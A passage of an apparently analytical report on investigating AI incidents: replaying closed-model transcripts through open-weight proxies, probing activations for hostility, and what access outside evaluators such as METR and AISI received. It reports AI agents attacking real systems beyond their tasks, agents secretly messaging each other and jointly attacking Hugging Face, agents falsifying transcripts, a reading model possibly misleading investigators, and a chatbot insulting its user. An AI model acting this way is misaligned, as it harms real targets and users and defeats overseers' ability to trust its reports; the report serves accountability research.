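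In the test incidents, the investigators could also measure the bias by comparing what a model said with a known fact, that the internet was real. No such fact exists for a companion chatbot that calls its user pathetic. The developer could test whether the chatbot becomes hostile when it receives only the sixtieth message, but neither result would be more correct than the other, and the test would not reveal a hidden belief.

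Resampling would be harder too. The Claude models were working without a human in the conversation, so another model only had to imitate the outputs of computer tools. To continue the companion's conversation for more than one reply, the other model would have to imitate a particular user who is becoming upset. The reminder experiment would be easier to adapt. The developer could insert an instruction to stay kind at different points before the sixtieth turn and see how many turns its effect lasts.

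The findings may not carry over to consumer products. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It did find that Mythos 5 tried to get around the limits of simulated environments in ordinary coding tasks, but that is very different from insulting a lonely user.

Anthropic also had strong reasons to investigate. Its models had entered real companies' systems, the incidents were public, and METR, an independent evaluation group, had agreed to examine them. Even so, Anthropic had given the fourth incident only a limited assessment by September, although that model had also broken into a real system and read someone's personal information. A developer would have much less reason to assign researchers to one user's distressing conversation with a companion chatbot.

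## Can an open-weight model stand in for the closed one?

If the companion's developer never investigates, an outsider can still use proxy replay, which means feeding the closed model's transcript to an open-weight model and reading the open model's activations. This requires only the transcript and a rented GPU. However, the resulting scores describe the open model, so their value depends on how closely its internal states match those of the closed model.

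### How a proxy replay works

Suppose the user exports all sixty turns of the conversation. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the proxy. A relative of the closed model is the natural first choice, such as Google's open-weight Gemma for its closed Gemini. If the developer has released no relative, the researcher has to pick a model that seems similar in size and purpose.
2. Convert the transcript. Each chat model expects its own markers around the system prompt, the user's messages and the replies. The researcher adds the proxy's markers and puts the companion's replies where the proxy's own would go. The start-up's system prompt is private, so the researcher should try several plausible ones, as well as none.
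3. Extract a hostility vector in the proxy, using contrasting prompts as before, and check by steering that it changes the proxy's behaviour.
4. Run the transcript through the proxy once, without generating anything. Score each of the companion's replies, and separately score the last token before each reply. Record how probable each token of the replies was according to the proxy.
5. Run the controls in the table below.
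6. Repeat everything with other open-weight models.

| Control | What a similarly high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same hostile reply after a single neutral message | The score reflects the wording of the reply, whatever came before it |
| The same conversation with a civil sixtieth reply | The score reflects the earlier conversation or the user's last message |
| Other long, affectionate conversations that stayed civil | The score is normal for conversations of this kind |
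| Hostile dialogue from a novel, formatted as a chat | The vector responds to hostile writing by anyone |

The companion also plays a character, which may affect step 3. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that predict a model's preferences while it plays one of seven personas. When the researchers applied each probe to the same model playing the other personas, the average correlation was only about 0.44. The study measured preferences rather than hostility, but it would be sensible to extract the vector while the proxy plays an affectionate companion.

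A persona vector may not be the best detector either. Researchers make one by taking the plain difference between group averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. As a detector, the plain difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, while directions that also accounted for the variation within each group reached 0.96 to 0.98. The best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference. A researcher should therefore use the persona vector for the steering check but consider a separate probe for scoring the transcript.

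### What the score measures

If the proxy's score for the sixtieth reply is far above its scores for the other fifty-nine, then its activations while processing that reply were similar to those it has when writing hostile text. A reply that calls the user pathetic would probably have this effect in any capable model, because a model has to represent the tone of a text to predict how it continues. In that case, the score confirms only what the screenshots already show.

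Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment test shows how well probes work on text that a model didn't write. The best probes separated positive from negative reviews almost perfectly in a set of 2,000 from Yelp. This result isn't evidence that the models shared the reviewers' sentiment.

Recomputing activations with the original weights gives the same result whether the model is reading its reply or writing it. The distinction matters for a proxy, because the transcript may contain words that the proxy would almost never have chosen. If the reply contains an insult, for example, the proxy may give nearly all its probability to a civil reply just before that point, so its activations there are those of a model about to be civil. A few tokens later, the proxy has processed the insult and its activations represent a hostile speaker.

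The score at the last token before the reply is therefore more informative than the score over the reply. In a model's own conversations, the score before the reply predicts how strongly the trait will appear next. If it is high in the proxy, and higher than in the control conversations, then the first fifty-nine turns and the user's last message were enough to bring the proxy close to hostility. That would be some evidence that the conversation could do the same to other models, but not enough to establish whether it did so to the companion.

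### The case for similar features

Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence that different models organize character in similar ways. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, recorded each model's average activations for each character, and found the main directions along which these averages varied. The first direction ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The order of the characters along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models.

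The three models matched less closely on finer distinctions. On the second direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's direction was nearly unrelated to theirs. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe the third direction as empathetic to blunt in Qwen and passionate to robotic in Llama. The companion's change from affection to contempt looks more like one of these finer distinctions than like a change from consultant to ghost. A proxy is therefore more likely to be right about whether a reply departs from an assistant's usual character than about which character has replaced it.

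These directions seem to form early, before a developer has given its model a particular personality. Lu and colleagues ran text written by the finished Gemma 2 through its base model (the version before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant) and found nearly identical directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3, an open model family, after about 0.22% of its initial training, and these vectors still steered the finished model. Since developers train on much of the same public text, a closed model probably has similar directions.

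Researchers have also transferred directions from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, which is 0.46 above chance, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of about 0.89. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

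*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) is closer to the companion's case, because its transferred vectors concern toxic text. Vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models could steer an 8-billion-parameter one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report a less encouraging result for a misaligned persona in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They took a direction for the persona from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its initial training with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The direction clearly affected the second model, but the effect was small even within one model family.

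All of these researchers had the weights of both models. The transfer studies make it plausible that the companion has a hostility direction, but they don't give outsiders a way to read it, because fitting a map to a closed model requires its activations.

Two models can also share a direction without being in the same state. Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to recognize questions that a model could not answer correctly, and the probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance in other models. Yet agreement between models on which questions they could not answer correctly was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Similarly, the proxy and the companion might both have a direction for hostility but differ in which conversations activate it.

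### What open-weight models reveal about character failures

Studies of open-weight models can show which conversations tend to go wrong, even without a transcript to replay. Lu and colleagues saw drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations in all three models they studied, regardless of which of three frontier models played the user. A failure that appears in every combination is less likely to be specific to one company's training.

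They also tested whether drift leads to harm. They used 2,750 opening exchanges to put each model into different characters, then followed every exchange with 440 harmful requests. The further a model was from its usual assistant character, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring those correlations shows that the drift score accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies, even when researchers read it from the model that wrote them. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far from the assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

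The most useful case for judging proxies is a closed model with an open-weight relative that fails in a similar way. In 2025, users reported that Gemini insulted itself after failing at tasks and in some cases deleted their projects. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to reproduce this in nine models, four of them open-weight. They gave the models impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejected the answers for up to eight turns. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

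In the eight-turn test, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed more distress than those other models, but it stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes broke down into fragments and rows of sad faces. Gemma therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for Gemini in this respect, while Qwen and OLMo seem poor ones. A researcher who tried to reproduce a Gemini breakdown with Qwen alone could have concluded that the conversation was harmless.

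Soligo and colleagues then looked for the stage of training at which the families diverge. They took 20 distressed replies from Gemma, paraphrased them to remove its style, cut them short, and had the base and finished versions of three models continue them. The base models behaved similarly, but post-training had made Gemma less stable and Qwen and OLMo more stable. From a neutral starting point on the puzzles, 6% of finished Gemma's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 2% for its base model and none for finished Qwen or OLMo.

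This is a problem for proxy replay because post-training is when developers shape a model's character. Lambert describes one part of it, training on human preferences, as largely a matter of style. A proxy may resemble a closed model in the directions it learned from public text but differ in how readily a conversation moves it along them.

### The same text in two nearly identical models

Soligo and colleagues also trained a copy of Gemma to express less frustration, using 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. Across their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. They then ran the original Gemma's frustrated replies through both versions, which amounts to a proxy replay, to find out whether the training had changed the model's internal states as well as its words.

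They scored each emotion by how much the middle layers favoured words for it at each point, using about 1,200 words for anger, sadness, joy and other emotions, and compared the scores with those from ordinary conversations. In one long exchange, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. On the same text, the retrained copy's anger and sadness scores never exceeded 0.2. Over 12 frustrated conversations, negative emotion scores peaked at about 1.5 in the original and 0.5 in the copy.

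Soligo and colleagues saw this as good news because it suggested that the copy was not merely hiding its distress. But it also shows a risk of using a proxy. The copy had the original's architecture, its initial training and nearly all of its post-training, yet if outsiders had had access only to the copy, a replay would have greatly understated the emotion in the original's activations.

This comparison is a hard test for a proxy because the extra training targeted exactly the trait the researchers measured. But developers of closed models also train for emotional steadiness, each in its own way. Lu and colleagues' result for Gemma's base model doesn't contradict this one, because they compared the directions in which characters differ, while Soligo and colleagues compared how far a given text moved each version of the model.

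### Causes that a proxy does not contain

A proxy can help test only some of the possible explanations for the companion's hostility. If the start-up publishes its old and new system prompts, a researcher can run the conversation through the proxy with each one. If the conversation itself was the trigger, several proxies may respond to it. But if the developer changed the model that week, the proxy never received the update. It would process both versions' replies with the same weights, so any difference in score would come from the text. Replaying GPT-4o's flattering replies from April 2025 through a proxy would have had the same limitation, because no open-weight model had gone through that round of training.

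A researcher also can't easily recreate a developer's update by guessing how it was made. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%, and the model's activations moved slightly away from the misaligned persona instead of toward it. So a researcher who knew exactly what data a developer had used could still get the wrong result by choosing a different training method.

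Open weights aren't enough to find a cause in training, even when the model under investigation is the open one. Soligo and colleagues could not determine what in Gemma's post-training had amplified its distress, because Google has not released the details or the intermediate versions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how to look for such a cause when this material is available. The interpretability company represented a behaviour of OLMo 2 7B and the model's training examples as vectors of activations, and matched the two. It then edited the training data and retrained the model to check that the behaviour changed.

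The export probably also lacks any hidden reasoning that the companion wrote before its sixtieth reply. The researcher could let the proxy write its own reasoning instead, but this would add a motive that the companion may never have had.

Agreement between proxies doesn't remove these problems. Such scores can depend mostly on the user's latest message, so three proxies may agree only because they processed the same message. The companion might have responded to it differently from all of them.

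### A test of substitution with nine Claude models

An Anthropic experiment designed to test whether newer models behave better also shows how far one model can stand in for another. Anthropic took three of the transcripts from its 2026 security incidents and stopped each one just before a harmful step. Nine Claude models then wrote the next turn, and Anthropic counted how often each declined to proceed. The table gives approximate results for the model that wrote each transcript and for three others.

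| Model writing the next turn | Mythos 5 transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript's own model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

On the Mythos 5 transcript, Sonnet 5 also declined every time, and most of the remaining models declined in 53% to 67% of samples. An investigator using Opus 5 in place of Mythos 5 would have concluded that a Claude model never takes this step, when Mythos 5 took it about three times in four. On the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 would have been an excellent substitute. A proxy's success on one incident is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next, even if both are of the same general kind.

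Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic chose the transcripts. It picked points where a particular model had done something harmful, so that model was likely to look worse than the others. Anthropic also warns that each of the other models continued from actions it hadn't taken, and for only one turn. Some of them might never have reached that situation on their own.

The experiment measures behaviour, not activations. Two models could have similar features active and still decide differently, so the experiment doesn't directly refute a proxy's reading. But if a proxy declines where the original went ahead, it lacks whatever made the original proceed, or something else in it outweighs that. The Claude models also share a developer and presumably many training methods, so an open-weight model from another company is likely to differ more.

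The published Mythos 5 transcript includes the model's reasoning, so anyone can run a proxy replay of that incident without the usual gap in the text. No outside group appears to have published one yet. A replay would be most useful for checking Anthropic's T-lens reading, which showed a slight rise in words of uncertainty where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. The T-lens needs only average activations, so a researcher could build a version for an open-weight model. If the open model showed a similar rise while processing the same sentences, the text alone could explain the signal, and there would be less reason to attribute it to unspoken doubt in Mythos 5. The absence of a rise would be ambiguous, because the two models may simply differ.

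### How to find out whether a proxy works

Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect investigators who lack access to a model to rely on surrogates, and they list as an open problem that there is no measure of how uncertain the resulting findings are. Researchers could start on this problem by treating open-weight models as if they were closed, then checking the findings from the surrogates against the models themselves.

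Suppose one team takes four open-weight models from different companies and treats each in turn as the closed one. The team produces hostile conversations with it in three ways: by changing the system prompt, by fine-tuning the model, and by talking to the unchanged model until it drifts. With 20 conversations for each cause and model, this gives 240 incidents. Each needs a matched control, which is a civil conversation of similar length and topic with the same model. A second team gets only the transcripts, in the form a user could export, and replays each one through the other three models.

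For each incident, the second team would have to say how the hidden model's own hostility score changed from turn to turn and which of the three causes was at work. The first team can check both answers because it has the weights and knows what it did. The proxies should also be compared with a language model that guesses from the transcript alone, because the replay adds nothing if activations from the wrong model don't improve on that guess.

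Researchers have to fix the scoring rule before they see the results. *A deception probe result changed*, a LessWrong post, describes putting a small Llama model's deliberately poor answers into a fixed template. The template raised AUROC by 0.207 for a probe that averaged over the whole answer, and lowered it by 0.192 for another that averaged over only the last four tokens. The author later corrected how the training answers had been made, so the exact figures may not hold, but a researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could have reported either an increase or a decrease.

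Real incidents with well-documented causes should come next, such as Grok's altered prompt in May 2025, GPT-4o's update and the Mythos 5 transcript. There are too few of these to estimate an error rate. The training data of newer open-weight models may also include accounts of these incidents, which could affect how those models represent the transcripts.

Even a good result would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the proxies identified the cause in 45 of 50 new incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 78% to 97%. The reliability of a positive finding also depends on how common the cause is. Suppose fine-tuning causes one incident in ten, and a replay detects 80% of those incidents but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 incidents, the replay would flag 8 correctly and 9 wrongly, so a flagged incident is slightly more likely to have some other cause.

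Using three proxies helps only if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.8% of cases. If they always fail on the same transcripts, the figure is still 20%. The 240 test incidents would show which case is closer to the truth.

How much a coder could write about the companion would depend on how far this testing had got:

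| Evidence available | Wording a coder could justify |
|---|---|
| Replay with no validation | "Three open-weight models score the sixtieth reply as hostile text." |
| Pre-reply scores also exceed those in matched controls | "The conversation moves several other models toward hostility. Its effect on the companion's model is unknown." |
| The method has identified causes in new incidents at a known error rate | "Potential cause: drift in a long conversation. In tests, this method was right in 45 of 50 incidents." |
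| The developer recomputes the score with the original weights | The developer's score, with its baseline, in place of the proxy's |

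## What access have outside investigators been given?

Between August and November 2026, outside groups examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with far better evidence than an incident tracker has. They read hidden reasoning, interviewed staff and sometimes ran the models themselves, but none appears to have read a model's activations. Public knowledge of the internal states behind these incidents comes from Anthropic's examination of its own models.

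### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

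The three investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. They also corrected mistakes during the later visits. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

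The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript where each was written. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had to trust OpenAI's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

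OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. A coder can use the report as evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but not to attribute the incident to a fault in training.

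About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, which the investigators could query with its filters against cyberattacks turned off.

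Without access to HPIM, outside investigators could not resample its decisions, the method that probably did most to overturn Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help them cheat on the exercises and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The evidence for these motives comes mostly from the agents' chains of thought. No outsider has been able to test whether HPIM would still have attacked if those reasons had not applied.

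The material METR lists includes the messages, the transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, but no activations. OpenAI could presumably still recompute the activations, since encrypting a model's weights doesn't destroy them.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one million. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled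 the investigators. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators need separate logs from the affected computers before they treat a transcript as proof of what an agent did.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others, and readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wariness of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction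 decisions.

### The UK institute's inquiry into its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already had the transcripts of its incident because it ran the test in which the incident happened. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

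For the October inquiry, Järviniemi and colleagues could run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the filters against cyberattacks turned off. They also had the full chain of thought of every model they analysed.

Their main experiment replayed the test from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the maintainer of a software project. They had the conversation up to that point compacted into a summary, as in the original test, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool outputs. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm anyone.

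After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's samples described the attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

These results differ from what Anthropic found for one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 dropped its original route after a single line stating that the target was on the public internet. The two experiments used different transcripts and supplied the information in different ways, so both results may be right, but neither gives a coder enough evidence for a general claim about what stops this model.

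Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

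AISI suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. It did not test this explanation, which would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The replay experiments measured actions, answers and written reasoning, so they establish the inconsistency well but don't identify what inside the model produced it.

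AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group got versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. That review is worth having because AISI was partly investigating itself, since in some runs its faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules.

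### METR at Anthropic

METR is also investigating the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement giving METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

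The arrangement with METR led Anthropic to a fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found the fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The first search had not found it because it missed some runs with internet access.

Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is separate from the incident investigation.

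METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under terms that changed within weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

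On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can criticize these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

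Other evaluators get less access. Those with the least carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has started on these terms.

| Inquiry | Who set the scope | What outsiders received | Could they run the model? | Activations | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the OpenAI incident | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, the agents' messages, conversations with staff | Only GPT-5.6 Sol | None listed | OpenAI could redact, and limited quotations |
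| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | An agreement between the two | Transcripts and access to staff | Not stated | Not stated | No veto under the October terms, but narrow redactions |
| Järviniemi and colleagues on AISI's incident | AISI | AISI's own transcripts, plus raw reasoning | Yes | None reported | AISI redacted sensitive details, and developers' rights are not stated |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment risk | One section of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | No | No | Anthropic could veto or redact |
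| METR on automated research | One section of Anthropic's risk report | A private version of the report and other non-public data | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose this |

### What METR wants investigators to have

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first is about what happened, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about the root cause, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the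 developer's planned remedy would work.

To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators should also be able to interview staff and have either complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. To find the root cause, they would use a language model to search the training data and find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training. The most thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which the developer leaves out part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes.

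This list does not include activations. Giving them lower priority seems sensible when looking for a root cause in training, since retraining is the decisive test. But investigators with everything on the list still could not support a mechanism label.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was much closer to the narrow kind. Investigators had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model, and training was outside the scope.

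### Ways to let outsiders read activations

The simplest method is for investigators to work on the developer's premises, using its tools while an employee watches or helps. They can ask for new readings as questions arise, and the weights never leave the building. But access ends with the visit. The investigators at OpenAI ran some experiments on an early visit that they could not repeat later with the full dataset.

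A restricted interface would let investigators work from elsewhere. For the companion chatbot, it could work like this:

1. The investigator sends the developer's server two sets of sample replies, hostile and civil.
2. The server runs both through the original model, computes the hostility vector and keeps it.
3. The investigator sends the companion's transcript, or the number of a saved conversation.
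4. The server recomputes the activations and returns one score per turn, along with scores for ordinary conversations.

The investigator never receives the activations, but could recover them if the interface accepted any direction instead of only a vector made from samples. For the toy reply with activations (3, 5, 7), requesting projections onto (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would return all three activations. For one token at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the same approach takes 8,192 requests. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of requests or by returning only averages over whole replies. To check which model the server had loaded, the investigator would need a fingerprint from the original conversation.

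In a secure environment, investigators run their own programs on the model's weights, using a machine with no outside connection, and the developer checks whatever they take away. They can steer the model and run other experiments that an interface might not allow. Someone could try to copy the weights, but a limit on the size of the results would make that very difficult. At two bytes per number, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, while sixty scores take up 120 bytes.

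Embedded evaluators could use any of these methods, and because they are already present when an incident happens, they could examine evidence before the company deletes it. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July and announced the agreement with METR on 9 September, 41 days later. If a company deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, the companion's transcript could be deleted while lawyers were still negotiating access.

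No large developer appears to offer outside incident investigators an interface to activations. METR's employees at Anthropic may be able to use internal tools that read them, since Anthropic's own investigators have such tools, but public descriptions of the arrangement don't make this clear. According to those descriptions, customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Excluding customer data and the architecture would be a problem in the companion case, because the conversation is customer data and an investigator needs to know at least something about the architecture to choose a layer and interpret its activations. So even the closest access that Anthropic has announced would not, on its standard terms, be enough to investigate one user's conversation using the model's internals.

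### Why developers limit access, and what critics reply

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives Anthropic's reasons for withholding information from evaluators. Some of it would help malicious actors, and details of training and computing power are trade secrets. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A Reuters report carried by NDTV cites a person familiar with the negotiations as saying that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which causes many disputes over redactions.

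Investigations also take up staff time. OpenAI's researchers answered questions and assembled datasets while conducting their own inquiry. The outside investigators wanted to know exactly when each agent had acted, but OpenAI said working this out for every action would take too much time and computing. It supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the investigators used those to check their own estimates for the rest.

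To address the risk of leaks, the evaluator METR sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts who can discuss it (METR, 2026). Its team at Anthropic also works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

These reasons are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A raw chain of thought or details of the architecture may help a competitor build a similar model, but a list of sixty hostility scores would help it very little. Privacy is a good reason not to let outsiders browse customers' conversations, but a weak reason to refuse when the user asks for an investigation and supplies the conversation.

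The main criticism is that the companies choose their investigators. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the OpenAI incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The experts want a federal body with the power to compel evidence. Platformer pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did.

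Evaluators' financial independence is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

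There is some evidence that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also had no payment from OpenAI to lose. But an evaluator that depends on invitations may still hesitate to offend the companies that invite it, as METR's remarks about its OpenAI report suggest.

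Selection also affects what incident trackers can learn from counting causes. The incident investigations here all concern agents that attacked real systems during tests. These incidents were serious and public, and the organizations that ran the tests had long transcripts of them. A tracker that counted causes only where outsiders had investigated would find many faulty test environments and no chatbots that had turned against a user, mostly because of which incidents get investigated.

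### A volunteer database with no agreement

The AI Incident Database has no contract with any of these companies, no secure premises and no staff whom a company has cleared to read confidential transcripts. Its entry on the events at AISI, *Incident 1633*, says that the models "reportedly" took 19 unsanctioned actions, which is appropriate wording because the editors can't check the count. The entry says the actions began on 26 July, while AISI's summary gives 25 July. An editor with access to the logs could quickly check which date is right.

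Access under a confidentiality agreement might not help much. People use a public database because they can trace each label to its evidence. If an editor assigned a mechanism label based on activations nobody else could see, readers would have to take it on trust. Volunteers would also take on legal risk, and a company could choose which of its incidents they examined.

Editors can get more out of inquiries by people who have access. When an entry cites one, it could state who set the scope, which models the investigators ran, whether they read activations and who could redact the report. For the OpenAI incident, readers would then know that the account of the agents' motives is based on written reasoning and that the investigators could not query the main model. Editors could also ask evaluators specific questions while an investigation is open, such as whether a score had a baseline from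 ordinary conversations. METR's terms with Anthropic might allow it to publish an answer, subject to redactions.

There is no such inquiry to cite for the companion. The user could give METR the conversation, which would avoid the problem of access to customer data, but the developer would still have to agree to run it through the original model. These voluntary arrangements don't oblige the developer to do that for one user's complaint.

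## Can the law require developers to provide internal evidence?

The European Commission can require a large developer to give inspectors access to its model, and an American court could probably order similar access in a lawsuit. But none of the laws below requires a developer to keep activations, and most incident-reporting rules would not apply to a chatbot that insulted one user. The table shows how the laws apply to the case of the companion that turned hostile.

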